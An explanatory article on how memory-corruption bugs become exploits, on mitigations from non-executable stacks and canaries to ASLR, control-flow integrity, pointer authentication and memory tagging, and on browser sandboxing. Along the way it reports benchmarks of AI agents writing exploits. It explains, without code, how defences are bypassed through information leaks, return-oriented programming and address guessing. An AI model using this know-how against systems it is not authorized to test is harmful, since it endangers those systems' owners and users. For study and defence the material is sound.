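# From AI-discovered bugs to working exploits against modern memory defences and sandboxes

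## What separates a bug from a working exploit

A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something the attacker chose, such as reading a private file or running the attacker's own instructions on the machine (arbitrary code execution). Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes a good deal of work. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually has only a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input that triggers the bug, most often crashing the program, but gives no control.

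Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, could find bugs some years before they could exploit many of them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (models that run tools and act on the results) 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that already triggered the bug, and asked for exploits. With the usual defences switched off and two hours per bug, the best model exploited 157 as instructed. It failed on more than four in five, even though it did not have to find the bugs itself. Some of them may be impossible to exploit, but the failure rate still needs explaining, and the explanation starts with how programs use memory.

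### How memory goes wrong

A program's memory is a long row of numbered cells. Each cell's number is its address, and a pointer is a stored address that gives the location of something else. Portland State University's course notes, *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, describe the regions that matter here. One holds the program's code. The heap holds data in space that the program requests as it runs and releases when it has finished. The stack holds the working data of each function (a piece of code that other code can call). Beside that data is the return address, where the processor continues once the function ends. Data from outside the program therefore sits right next to values that control what the processor does next.

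Most browsers and operating systems rely heavily on C and C++, which leave programmers to check that every read and write stays inside its proper block of memory, and programmers sometimes forget to do so.

A cinema's booking program might store each booking in a heap block with sixteen bytes for the customer's name, followed by the amount owed and a pointer to the code that prints the ticket. If the program copies in the name without checking its length, a seventeenth character changes the amount owed. A longer name overwrites the pointer, and the next time the program prints that ticket, it jumps to the address encoded by the extra characters. This mistake, called a buffer overflow, can also overwrite a return address on the stack.

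Now suppose a customer cancels. The program frees the block but leaves a pointer to it in the list of tonight's bookings. Another customer then writes a comment, which the program stores in the freed block. When the program next goes through tonight's list, it reads the comment as a booking and treats the customer's text as an amount and a code pointer. This kind of bug is called a use-after-free. *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, describes the general trick as getting two objects to share the same memory and using one to change the meaning of the other.

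The cinema also sells gift vouchers, and a voucher record stores its serial number in the same position where a booking record stores its code pointer. If part of the program treats a voucher as a booking, it will use the serial number as a code address. This bug is called type confusion, and it can happen without writing past the end of a buffer or freeing memory too early.

Memory-safety bugs account for a large share of real attacks, but far from all. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), which is based on vulnerabilities attackers are known to have used, ranks use-after-free second with 14 entries and out-of-bounds writes third with 12. First is a kind of command injection that involves no memory corruption. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the maker) that attackers exploited in 2025.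 VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast* puts the share that were memory-safety bugs at roughly 35%.

### The ladder from crash to control

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) describe exploitation as a ladder and grade models by how far up they get. The idea is useful well beyond their benchmark.

The first step is reaching the faulty code. In the cinema program, that means finding which form leads to the careless copying and how it must be filled in. This requires knowing how input travels through the program, though someone who has the patch (the maker's fix) can mostly locate the faulty code from it. The next step is triggering the bug, which requires the exact condition under which the code fails, such as a name that is too long or a cancellation at the wrong moment. The usual result is a crash. Bugcrowd, the security company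 where Brumley also works, reports that security teams typically ask for a fix at this stage but don't treat it as a high priority, because the attacker can only stop the program.

An exploit, unlike a crash report, requires a primitive, which is a limited, repeatable power gained from a bug. An overlong name gives the attacker a primitive if it can set the price to a chosen value every time, rather than just scrambling it. To get a primitive, the attacker has to know what lies beside the faulty block of memory when the bug is triggered, and often has to arrange it by making the program claim and free blocks in a careful order. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert call this data layout knowledge in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). They list three other kinds of knowledge that an exploit may need: what the data means, where the code is, and which instructions the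 code contains.

A much stronger attacker can read and write at any address. Attackers often get this ability by corrupting a pointer that the program will later use, so that an ordinary operation like displaying a booking reads from an address the attacker chose. The attacker still needs to know which addresses to target. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads code and data at unpredictable places, so the attacker usually needs an information leak first, meaning a bug or primitive that reveals memory contents. According to Portland State University, ASLR moves a whole library of code as a unit, so a single leaked address inside it reveals all the others.

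The attacker must then take control of execution, traditionally by overwriting a return address or a code pointer. Modern systems prevent bytes that arrived as data from running, so exploits tend to string together fragments of code that the program already contains. The attacker therefore needs to know the code as well as the data, including which fragments exist and where they are in memory.

An attacker who controls a program may still be confined by a sandbox, a boundary that limits what the program can reach. Browsers run the code of web pages inside one. Escaping it generally takes another vulnerability, in software outside the sandbox, which the attacker must also turn into a working exploit. An exploit chain joins several exploits, each of which crosses one boundary. Under bounty rules that took effect in November 2025, Apple offers up to $300,000 for code execution in the process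 that handles web pages combined with a sandbox escape, more than it offers for the code execution alone.

The ladder is a simplification. An attacker can also meet a security boundary partway up, as in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, which has an inner sandbox that the attacker must escape before reading memory outside it. Some attacks, which Jacobs and colleagues class as data-only, never take control of execution. For example, a customer who sets the price to zero cheats the cinema without running any foreign code. Real exploits also return to earlier steps. A small read yields an address, the address makes a better write possible, and the write improves the read. For that reason, Jacobs and colleagues draw exploitation as a graph, with capabilities as points and the attacker's actions as links. They test a defence by removing the links it blocks and checking whether the attacker can still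 reach any of their goals.

### Exploitation as programming

It is often hard to tell whether a particular bug can be turned into a working exploit. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives the clearest explanation of why.

Dullien models the program the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, with a set of permitted states and rules for moving between them on each input. This is possible for any program on a computer with finite memory. The actual software emulates this ideal machine on a general-purpose processor, which has far more states. Some of the extra states are brief, harmless steps between permitted states. The rest correspond to nothing in the design. Dullien calls these weird states, and a vulnerability is a way to reach one.

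Software can keep running after it enters a state its ordinary steps were never meant for, and each further input triggers another of those steps. For the attacker, the inputs are now instructions and the software is the processor that runs them. This accidental computer is called the weird machine, a term that *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) traces to the researcher Sergey Bratus. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the original design's security rules.

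In a worked example, a tiny server stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so the security rule is that after *n* requests, an attacker's chance of having obtained someone else's secret must not exceed *n*/2³², which is no better than guessing. The attacker is given the unrealistically strong power to pause the server once, at any moment, and flip any single bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

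One version of the server keeps its records in a linked list, where each record consists of a password, a secret and a link to the next record. The attacker stores and withdraws a few records to arrange memory, then flips a bit so that one link points one cell too far. The server still runs its code as written, but it now reads a record that starts one cell late. It treats one of the attacker's own secrets as the password and the victim's password, which is in the next record in memory, as the link. When the attacker withdraws this false record, the server writes a new link over the victim's password, replacing it with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then uses that number as the password in one more request, which returns the victim's secret.

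The other version keeps its pairs in a plain array and searches from one end to the other. Dullien proves that the flipped bit barely helps an attacker here, since an attacker without it could achieve the same result with at most 10,000 extra requests, which is small compared with the roughly four billion possible passwords. The same design, facing the same attacker, is therefore exploitable in one implementation and safe in the other because of a choice of data structure that a programmer might make for speed.

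One working exploit is enough to show that a bug is exploitable. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, calls an exploit "a constructive proof of vulnerability". Showing that no exploit exists is harder, because it means ruling out every possible program for a computer that nobody designed, whose instructions the attacker has to discover by experiment, and which may have many possible starting states. Many experts have wrongly dismissed bugs as useless to attackers. Dullien's examples include bugs in the mail server Sendmail, a copying error in the web server Apache, and Rowhammer, a hardware fault that flips bits in memory chips. The array proof shows that unexploitability can be proved, but it covers only a 45-line program and one flipped bit. Dullien considers such statements "supremely difficult" for complex systems.

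CS 161 teaches students to assume that any buffer overflow is exploitable. Apple, which pays for bug reports, warns that "Not every crash is exploitable" and generally gives no reward for assertion failures, where a program's own internal check stops it. Both positions are reasonable, since a programmer should fix the overflow anyway and a buyer cannot pay for every crash.

Still, one case from Wang and colleagues shows that such a crash can lead to code execution. The supplied input made a debug build of V8 stop at an assertion, while the ordinary release build reported only a harmless error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked out that the fault depended on the kind of object involved, not the particular value in the report. It substituted a different object and got an out-of-bounds read, then reads of arbitrary memory, then code execution. It did this with ASLR and the sandboxes off, and failed with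 them on. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, frequently gave up early after judging a bug non-exploitable. It is unknown how often they were right, because some tasks in the benchmark have no reference exploit. Human specialists also misjudge what will work. Bugcrowd reports that for one V8 bug from 2023, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with an approach that experts had dismissed as too complicated.

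### Questions for judging a result

A report that an AI system "wrote an exploit" can describe very different achievements, which readers can mostly tell apart by asking a few questions.

The significance of an exploit depends partly on whether it ran against the real product or a test build. Researchers often test one component alone. Wang and colleagues and Lee and Brumley both ran V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in a bare command-line shell, without the sandbox that surrounds a web page in Chrome. The engine was real, but an exploit against it is at most the first half of an attack on the browser, because the attacker would still have to escape the sandbox.

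Whether a bug can be exploited also depends on which defences are on. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the successful tasks with standard defences enabled, the best model's total fell from 157 exploits to 45. The larger number therefore overstates the danger to deployed software.

It also matters whether the model found the bug itself or was given it, and what help it had. Lee and Brumley supplied the patch but no triggering input, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied a triggering input and a description, and withheld the patch by default. Agents do not always exploit the bug they are given. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of the *ExploitGym* targets, but in 90 of those cases it used a different flaw. Those 90 count as failures if the test is whether it can exploit the given bug, but they may be more striking evidence of skill than the rest.

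People chose the target, wrote the instructions and built the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory. Small choices in this setup can change the results a lot. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders during a run, the number of bugs from which GPT-5.5 built at least a primitive inside the V8 sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8.

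How often a model produces an exploit is a separate measure from how often the finished exploit works. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per bug and kept the best results across them, but they counted a capability only if the submission demonstrated it in all three randomized rounds. Some of the exploits in *ExploitGym* got past ASLR partly by guessing a few bits of an address. Such an exploit may crash its target several times before it works, and in a real attack somebody might notice. Weaponization means making an exploit work reliably on real, fully defended systems, across versions and without an obvious crash, and neither benchmark measures it.

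Finally, a model's own claim of success is weak evidence that an exploit works, so the better tests require proof that is hard to fake. Apple's devices pick random values at startup, and a researcher proves control by making the vulnerable process read from, write to or jump to an address set by one of those values. The address then appears in the crash log. Lee and Brumley use similar random challenges and no judge. Wang and colleagues hide a secret that only unauthorized code execution can reach, then ask AI judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. Those doing the checking may also have a stake in the results. Anthropic helped run the *ExploitGym* tests of Mythos Preview, which only a Claude-based judge scored, and Bugcrowd builds training environments for leading AI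 labs.

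## Defences against memory corruption, 1997 to 2025

A mitigation is a defence that leaves a bug in place but makes it harder to exploit. Software makers have relied on mitigations since the late 1990s because nobody can find every bug in advance, and rewriting billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages is unrealistic. *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) classifies these defences by the step of an attack that each one blocks.

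The classic attack to take over a program's flow of execution has six steps on their map. First, a pointer becomes invalid, as in an overflow or a use-after-free. The program then reads or writes through it, which lets the attacker change a code pointer, such as a return address. The attacker has to know what address to put there. The program then has to jump to that address, and the code there has to do something the attacker wants. Defenders started near the end of this sequence, where checks added little overhead, and took almost thirty years to reach the beginning.

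### Non-executable memory and canaries

In the mid-1990s, an attacker could take control of a program with a single stack overflow. An overlong input wrote the attacker's instructions onto the stack and replaced the function's return address with the address of those instructions. When the function returned, the processor ran them.

One defence was to stop the processor from running instructions stored on the stack. In *Non-executable stack* (May 1997), the pseudonymous Solar Designer released a new version of a Linux patch that did this. An attacker could still put instructions on the stack, but the program would crash when it jumped to them.

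Three weeks later, in *Non-executable stack patch*, Solar Designer explained how to get around it. The attacker can overwrite the return address with the address of a function already in memory. Nearly every program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes a function that runs any command. This attack, return-into-libc, needs no new code, but the attacker has to know the function's address, which depends on the exact version of libc and even on the compiler that built it. Solar Designer thought this difficulty made the patch worth having. If a malicious web page uses the address for the wrong version, the visitor's browser crashes, and the visitor may not return to the page.

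In August, *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* presented a working exploit of this kind and a fix that moved libraries to addresses containing a zero byte. C treats a zero byte as the end of text, so most careless copying stops there, before the attacker can add the arguments the function needs. Early the next year, Rafal Wojtczuk posted a way to defeat the patch. Solar Designer replied with a short FAQ, which said that people could bypass the patch, that there was still a reason to use it, and that they should still fix known overflows.

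Cowan (1997) announced a different defence, *StackGuard*, that December. It was an addition to the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. It placed a secret random number, the canary, between a function's working data and its return address. Before the function returned, the program checked the canary and stopped if it had changed. An overflow writes one continuous run of bytes, so it can't reach the return address without changing the canary.

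Cowan, Pu and colleagues then tested StackGuard against eight existing exploits, two of which had appeared after they built it. The canaries stopped all eight as written. After some adjustment, two worked again because they didn't need the return address. One overwrote a function pointer and the other global data. Newsham (1997) had pointed out this weakness in a mailing-list reply the day after the announcement: "You are only protecting the return address." Canaries also fail if the attacker can read the secret number or write directly to a chosen place beyond it. The overlong name in the cinema program would also get through, because it overwrites a code pointer in a heap block, where there is no canary.

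Non-executable memory spread beyond the stack. PaX, a project that hardened Linux, enforced the rule that no region of memory may be both writable and executable. Its design notes, last revised in 2003, divide attacks into those that bring in new code, those that run existing code out of order, and those that run existing code in its proper order on altered data. The rule stops only the first kind. Critics had dismissed such defences because an attacker could switch to return-into-libc. PaX pointed out that one could dismiss a defence against return-into-libc on the same grounds, since the attacker could switch back to injecting code. Used together, the two defences block both routes.

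Browsers need an exception to the rule because their JavaScript engines write machine code while they run. As a result, some memory briefly holds code that an attacker might change.

### The odds of guessing an address

ASLR shifts a program's main memory regions by random amounts each time it starts, so an attacker no longer knows the addresses that return-into-libc depends on. On 32-bit PCs, PaX randomised 16 bits of the address of the region holding the libraries and 24 bits of the stack's address.

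With *n* random bits there are 2ⁿ equally likely positions, so one blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, and the attacker's chances then depend on how the program restarts. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) analyses the two main cases.

Some servers handle each visitor in a copy of a parent process, and every copy inherits the parent's memory layout. An attacker can therefore rule out each wrong guess. The right position is equally likely to be found on any attempt from the first to the 2ⁿth, so the expected number of attempts is the average of the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ, which is (2ⁿ + 1)/2, or roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹.

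If the program picks a new layout after every crash, the attacker learns nothing from a failed guess. With n random bits, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of attempts is 2ⁿ. For 16 bits, the attacker needs on average about 32,768 attempts against a fixed layout and 65,536 against a changing one. Changing the layout as often as possible therefore only doubles the expected number of attempts, as one extra random bit would.

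The difference is larger in the worst case. An attacker who makes 65,536 different guesses against a fixed layout is certain to succeed. If the layout changes after every guess, the probability of success after the same number of guesses is about 63%, from the PaX formula 1 − (1 − 2⁻¹⁶)⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

Shacham and colleagues also ran the attack on the Apache web server, in which they had planted an overflow. The memory layout stayed the same between guesses, a wrong guess crashed only one process, and the right guess caused a visible delay. Over ten runs, the attack took 216 seconds on average and at most 810. It was faster because the two machines shared a fast local network and the server ran up to 150 processes at once. An attack a hundred times slower would still have taken six hours on average.

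PaX had always recommended pairing ASLR with a monitor that shuts a program down after a few crashes. If the monitor allows ten, an attacker guessing 16 bits succeeds about once in 6,500 attacks, and changing the layout between guesses hardly affects those odds. Shacham and colleagues doubted that such a monitor would work in practice, because anyone could take a website offline by crashing it on purpose, and a patient attacker could stay under the limit. At nine guesses a minute, 32,768 guesses take about two and a half days. They considered 64-bit processors more promising because these leave room for at least 40 random bits. At the speed of their experiment, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years on average.

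An information leak removes the need to guess addresses, however many random bits the system used. Suppose a function is 5,000 bytes from the start of a library, and an attacker with a copy of the library sees that the function's address in the running program is 905,000. The library must start at 900,000, so a function 7,200 bytes in must be at 907,200, and the attacker can locate everything else in the library the same way. PaX acknowledged in its design notes that an attacker who can read the program's memory succeeds with 100% reliability. By 2013, Szekeres and colleagues considered leaks the main way to defeat ASLR. Browsers are especially exposed because a web page can run a script that reads the leaked address and immediately builds the rest of the exploit.

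The kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own version of ASLR, called KASLR, which loads it at a random address each time the machine starts. A wrong guess can crash the whole machine, which then restarts with a new layout, so blind guessing is slow and conspicuous. But a leaked kernel address stays useful until the next restart.

### Code reuse and control-flow integrity

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that an attacker can reuse a program's code without calling any of its functions. This removed an apparent limit of return-into-libc, which depended on the functions a program contained. Programs contain many short instruction sequences, called gadgets, that end in a return. One might add two numbers, and another might store a value in memory. A return instruction takes the next address off the stack and jumps to it, so an attacker who fills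 the stack with gadget addresses makes the processor run one gadget after another. In this technique, called return-oriented programming, the list of addresses acts as a program. *Return-Oriented Programming* (Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, 2012) showed on two very different processor designs that the technique can perform any computation without injected code.

Abadi and colleagues had already proposed a general defence against code reuse in 2005, called control-flow integrity (CFI), which checks where a program's jumps lead. An attacker can't divert most jumps, because their destinations are written into the program's read-only code. The vulnerable jumps, which include returns and calls through function pointers, look up their destinations as the program runs. Abadi and colleagues analysed a program in advance to work out which destinations its design allows, labelled each one, and added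 a check for the right label before every vulnerable jump. The scheme relies on non-executable data, since an attacker could otherwise write new code with a valid label.

A gadget in the middle of a function normally has no label, so a jump to it fails. The more finely the labels distinguish between destinations, the less freedom an attacker has. Precise labels require analysing the whole program together with all its libraries, which is awkward when developers build and update libraries separately. The original implementation gave the same label to every function that any pointer might call. In the cinema program, an attacker could then redirect the pointer for printing a ticket to the code for issuing a refund, provided the program calls the refund code through a pointer elsewhere.

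Specialists call a jump or call through a pointer a forward edge, and a return a backward edge. Many CFI systems check only forward edges, because a list drawn up in advance works poorly for returns. Suppose forty places in the cinema program call the function that formats prices. The list has to allow returns to all forty, but only the place that made the current call is correct. To know which place that is, the system has to track calls as they happen. *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016), a survey by Burow and colleagues, concludes that full protection has to cover both kinds of edge, and that without precise checks on returns even a careful analysis of forward edges loses precision.

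A shadow stack tracks return addresses by keeping a second copy of each in a separate place and comparing the two when the function returns. Unlike a canary, it has no secret that could leak, and it catches a direct overwrite of the return address. Szekeres and colleagues built one in software that slowed programs by 5% on average, but an attacker could change the second copy too. An earlier system that locked the copy against writing made programs ten times slower.

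Processor makers eventually solved this in hardware. In Intel's version, which reached PC processors in 2020, a call instruction saves the return address on both stacks, a return instruction compares the two copies, and ordinary write instructions can't change the shadow copy. Shadow stacks don't protect function pointers, however. According to the *Survey of Control-Flow Integrity Techniques for Embedded and Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2021), the spread of defences for return addresses pushed attackers towards forward edges, such as calls through function pointers, which are harder to protect.

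Apple took another approach in 2018 with pointer authentication, which can cover both directions. The processor computes a short signature from the pointer, a secret key and some information about where the program uses the pointer, then stores the signature in the pointer's spare bits. The processor checks the signature before the program follows the pointer. An attacker who overwrites the pointer without knowing the key will almost certainly leave it with an invalid signature. But the attacker may still be able to copy a correctly signed pointer to another place where the same signature is valid, or get the program to sign a pointer of the attacker's choice.

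Processors save time by running instructions before they know whether the program needs them, then discarding the results if it doesn't. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* acknowledges that the company's first implementation leaked small timing differences during this speculative execution, from which an attacker could have identified a valid signature. Wrong guesses made this way never crash the program, so the attacker loses only time and crash monitoring can't detect the attempts.

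### Attacks that leave the control flow alone

CFI, shadow stacks and signed code pointers all check where execution goes. A data-only attack instead changes data the program relies on, while the code runs as designed. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether the current user is an administrator. If an overflow changes it from false to true, the program carries out privileged operations for that user. Every call still goes to a permitted function and every return goes back to its caller, so even a perfect forward-edge check and a perfect shadow stack would not detect the attack.

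ASLR may not help either. If the variable is next to the faulty buffer, the attacker only needs to know the distance between them, which usually stays the same when the whole region moves. This is the third kind of attack in PaX's scheme, and PaX rated it 100% reliable when the attacker needs no addresses. In a kernel, the data might be the record of which user a process belongs to, and changing it can give an ordinary user's program full control of the machine (privilege escalation).

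The attacker does have to find data that matters in the particular program and a bug that reaches it, whereas a technique for hijacking execution often works on many programs. Defenders can't easily tell in advance which variables are critical, so a general defence has to protect nearly all of them. Data-flow integrity tries to do this by recording which instruction last wrote each piece of data and checking, before each read, that the program's design allows that instruction to write it. Full memory safety goes further and checks, every time a pointer is used, that it stays within the bounds of its block of memory and that the block still exists. Figures collected by Szekeres and colleagues show that both were too slow for wide use.

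| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In general use in 2013 | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes | Direct overwrite of the return address |
| Non-executable data | 0% | 0% | Yes | Code reuse |
| ASLR for libraries | 0% | 0% | Yes | Information leak |
| Shadow stack in software | 5% | 12% | No | Corrupted function pointer |
| Abadi's CFI with a shadow stack | 21% | 56% | No | Imprecise list of destinations |
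| Data-flow integrity | 104% | 155% | No | Imprecise analysis |
| Full memory safety (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% | 300% | No | None |

Most of the numbers come from the tools' own developers, who used different machines and test programs, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% were rarely widely adopted, and that incompatibility with existing libraries prevented the adoption of some that slowed programs less. The only defence with no known bypass more than doubled running time.

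### Memory tagging

Memory tagging approximates memory safety with less overhead, and the processor does the checks. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, published its version in 2019. Each block of memory gets a small number, its tag, and every valid pointer to the block carries the same tag. When the program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and can stop the program if they differ. The check happens at the second step of the attack, before the attacker has corrupted anything, so in principle it blocks data-only attacks as well as hijacks.

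Arm's tags are four bits long, which allows 16 values. If a pointer strays into a block with a random tag, the access goes undetected 1 time in 16 because the tags happen to match. A single check is therefore far weaker than 16-bit ASLR, where a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 65,536. But the processor checks every access to tagged memory, and an exploit usually needs several bad ones. The chance that three independent bad accesses all pass is (1/16)³, or 1 in 4,096, so the processor catches at least one 99.98% of the time.

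The three accesses are not independent if they all use the same stale pointer to the same block. Once the first passes, the others pass too, so the attacker's chance is still 1 in 16. An attacker who can read the tags doesn't have to guess them.

Apple designed its Memory Integrity Enforcement to address these weaknesses. Privacy Guides' *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS* (2025) reports that Apple announced the system on 9 September 2025 for the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air. The allocators, the software that hands out heap memory, first group blocks by the type of data they hold and keep different types on separate 16-kilobyte pages. This makes it hard to get two kinds of object to share the same memory. Tags then separate blocks within a group. Neighbouring blocks always get different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails every time, rather than having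 a 1-in-16 chance of getting through. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so that old pointers no longer match.

Apple also found faults in Arm's original design and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which came out in 2022. The original had a mode that reported a bad access only after a delay, during which an attacker could keep going. Apple always checks immediately. The original also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as global variables, so an attacker could use a bug in tagged memory to reach it. To keep tags secret, Apple designed its processors so that tag values don't affect speculative execution. Researchers had shown that speculative execution could reveal tags on Google's Pixel phones, which let them bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

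Others used tagging as a defence before Apple did. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system popular on Pixel phones, already had something similar, and that Google offered tagging to at-risk users who opted in. On the new iPhones, tagging is on by default for the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

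The evidence that the defence works comes mostly from Apple. Its own attack team attacked the design from 2020 to 2025, at first on paper and later on prototype hardware. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones, substituting new bugs for those the defence blocked, but couldn't restore any of the chains. Five years of work by specialists with inside knowledge is a serious test, but their failure doesn't prove that no exploit exists, and Apple acknowledges that some bugs survive.

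The cinema program has examples of both kinds. After the booking was cancelled, the typed allocators would probably have kept the other customer's comment out of the freed block, and the stale pointer would have the wrong tag. The overlong name passes the tag check because it changes the amount owed without leaving its own booking block, and the whole block has one tag. Apple says that overflows inside a single block are extremely rare, and that few would lead to a complete exploit.

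### Why one bug stopped being enough

In 1997, a single overflow could both insert the attacker's code and make the processor run it. By 2012, an attacker exploiting a well-defended program had to find out where the program's code was and then reuse pieces of it. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that did this, against targets including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. In every case the attacker used a memory write to corrupt another pointer, then got the program to read through it and reveal an address. A sufficiently powerful bug could therefore still let an attacker both locate the code and reuse it.

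Many bugs give an attacker only a limited ability, such as reading a few bytes or writing a value the attacker can't choose. Against a program from 1997, a limited write could be enough, because addresses were predictable and nothing checked where the program jumped. With ASLR on, the same write may be useless until a second bug leaks an address. With CFI, a shadow stack and signed pointers as well, the attacker needs either a destination that the checks allow or critical data that the write can reach, and may have neither. Memory tagging can stop the attempt before it yields any primitive.

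Each extra step also makes an exploit less reliable. If five independent steps each work 90% of the time, all five succeed together only 59% of the time. Memory corruption bugs used to be largely interchangeable, so an attacker who lost one to a patch could replace it with another. In Apple's tests, blocking one step often broke the whole chain and left most of its remaining parts useless. In a browser, an attacker who gets past all these defences usually still needs another bug to escape the sandbox.

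## Browser and kernel sandboxes, 2008 to 2025

Before 2008, most browsers ran as one program with all of the user's rights, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the image decoder could read the user's files and install software. Google released Chrome in 2008. In *A new approach to browser security* (2008), the open-source Chromium project behind Chrome conceded that perfect code was almost impossible in software as large as a browser. Chrome's developers therefore assumed that attackers would sometimes take over the code that handles web pages, and tried to limit what they would gain.

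### Two kinds of process

An operating system keeps the memory of each running program, or process, separate. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes how Chrome used this separation to divide the browser into processes. A renderer process does the risky work of parsing pages, running their JavaScript and decoding their images, and produces a picture of the page. The browser process holds the cookies and saved passwords, draws on the screen, and handles the network and disk.

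On Windows, the renderer ran with credentials that failed almost every permission check. To reach anything outside its own memory, it had to send a request to the browser process, which could refuse. The browser process restricted file uploads, for example, because an attacker who controlled a renderer could otherwise steal any file on the disk. It displayed the file picker itself and let that renderer upload only what the user picked.

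To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in a year. Of the 54 that allowed arbitrary code execution, 38 were in the kinds of code that Chrome confines to the renderer. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and 8 of those came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, which more sandboxing would not have fixed. These are bugs in other browsers, so the figures are only a rough guide to Chrome.

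The first design left large gaps. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. The renderer could also request data for any site, so an attacker who controlled it could obtain every site's cookies and read the saved passwords. Barth and colleagues accepted this because stricter separation would have broken existing websites.

### Filtering system calls

A renderer that can't open files still has to call the kernel, for instance to get more memory. Each such request, or system call, runs kernel code, and a bug in that code could let an attacker out of the sandbox. *Introducing Chrome's next-generation Linux sandbox* (2012) describes a then-new Linux feature that reduces this exposure. Chrome gives the kernel a small filter program, which runs on every system call the renderer makes and allows or blocks it based on its number and parameters. Two calls can do nearly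 the same job while exposing very different amounts of kernel code, so Chrome can allow the safer one and block the other.

The filter cannot reliably decide which files a process may open, because it receives only the address of the file's name, and another thread (a second line of execution in the same memory) could change the name after the check. A separate helper process has to make that decision and open the file. Chrome therefore uses the filter on top of an older sandbox that blocks access to files, the network and other processes. It uses both layers because, according to Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*, renderers handle untrusted input and "are likely to be compromised".

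### One site per process

By the late 2010s, much of what an attacker wanted was in web accounts rather than on disk. A malicious page could embed the victim's bank in a frame, and Chrome would often load both in one renderer process. In early 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use speculative execution to read memory a program should not be able to read. A script could use Spectre to read the rest of its process's memory without exploiting a browser bug.

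*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes Chrome's answer. Each renderer handles only one site, so a frame from another site gets a different renderer even when it appears in the same page. The browser process keeps track of which renderer belongs to which site. If the renderer for a malicious site requests a bank's cookies, the browser process refuses, even if the renderer identifies itself as the bank's. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code and increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13%. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, site isolation became the default for all sites on desktop computers in Chrome 67. Android phones got it in Chrome 77, but only for sites that users log into, to save memory.

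Site isolation is fairly coarse. Pages on different subdomains of google.com count as one site and may share a renderer. A page can also include images and scripts from other sites, which then enter its process. Site isolation relies on the operating system to keep processes apart, so a kernel bug can defeat it.

Firefox took longer to give each site its own process. It had used several processes since version 48, as Winaero's *Site Isolation is coming soon with Firefox 88 Beta* notes, but in April 2021 it still spread all ordinary websites over eight "content processes", its name for renderers. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) warned that a bank's site and an attacker's could end up in the same process. Desktop Firefox separated them by December 2021.

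### Smaller sandboxes inside the renderer

Renderers handle fonts, images, sound and video with dozens of third-party libraries, nearly all written in C. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2018, a contestant exploited Firefox through an out-of-bounds write in an audio library. Moving every such library into its own process would use too much memory and require too much rewriting. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) presented RLBox, a less demanding method that confines a library while leaving it in the renderer's process.

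Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains how Firefox 95 sandboxes individual libraries. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly, a format whose code can't touch memory outside a set region or jump to unexpected parts of the program, and then compiles the result to ordinary machine code that keeps both restrictions. The first five libraries sandboxed this way handled fonts, spelling, audio files and XML.

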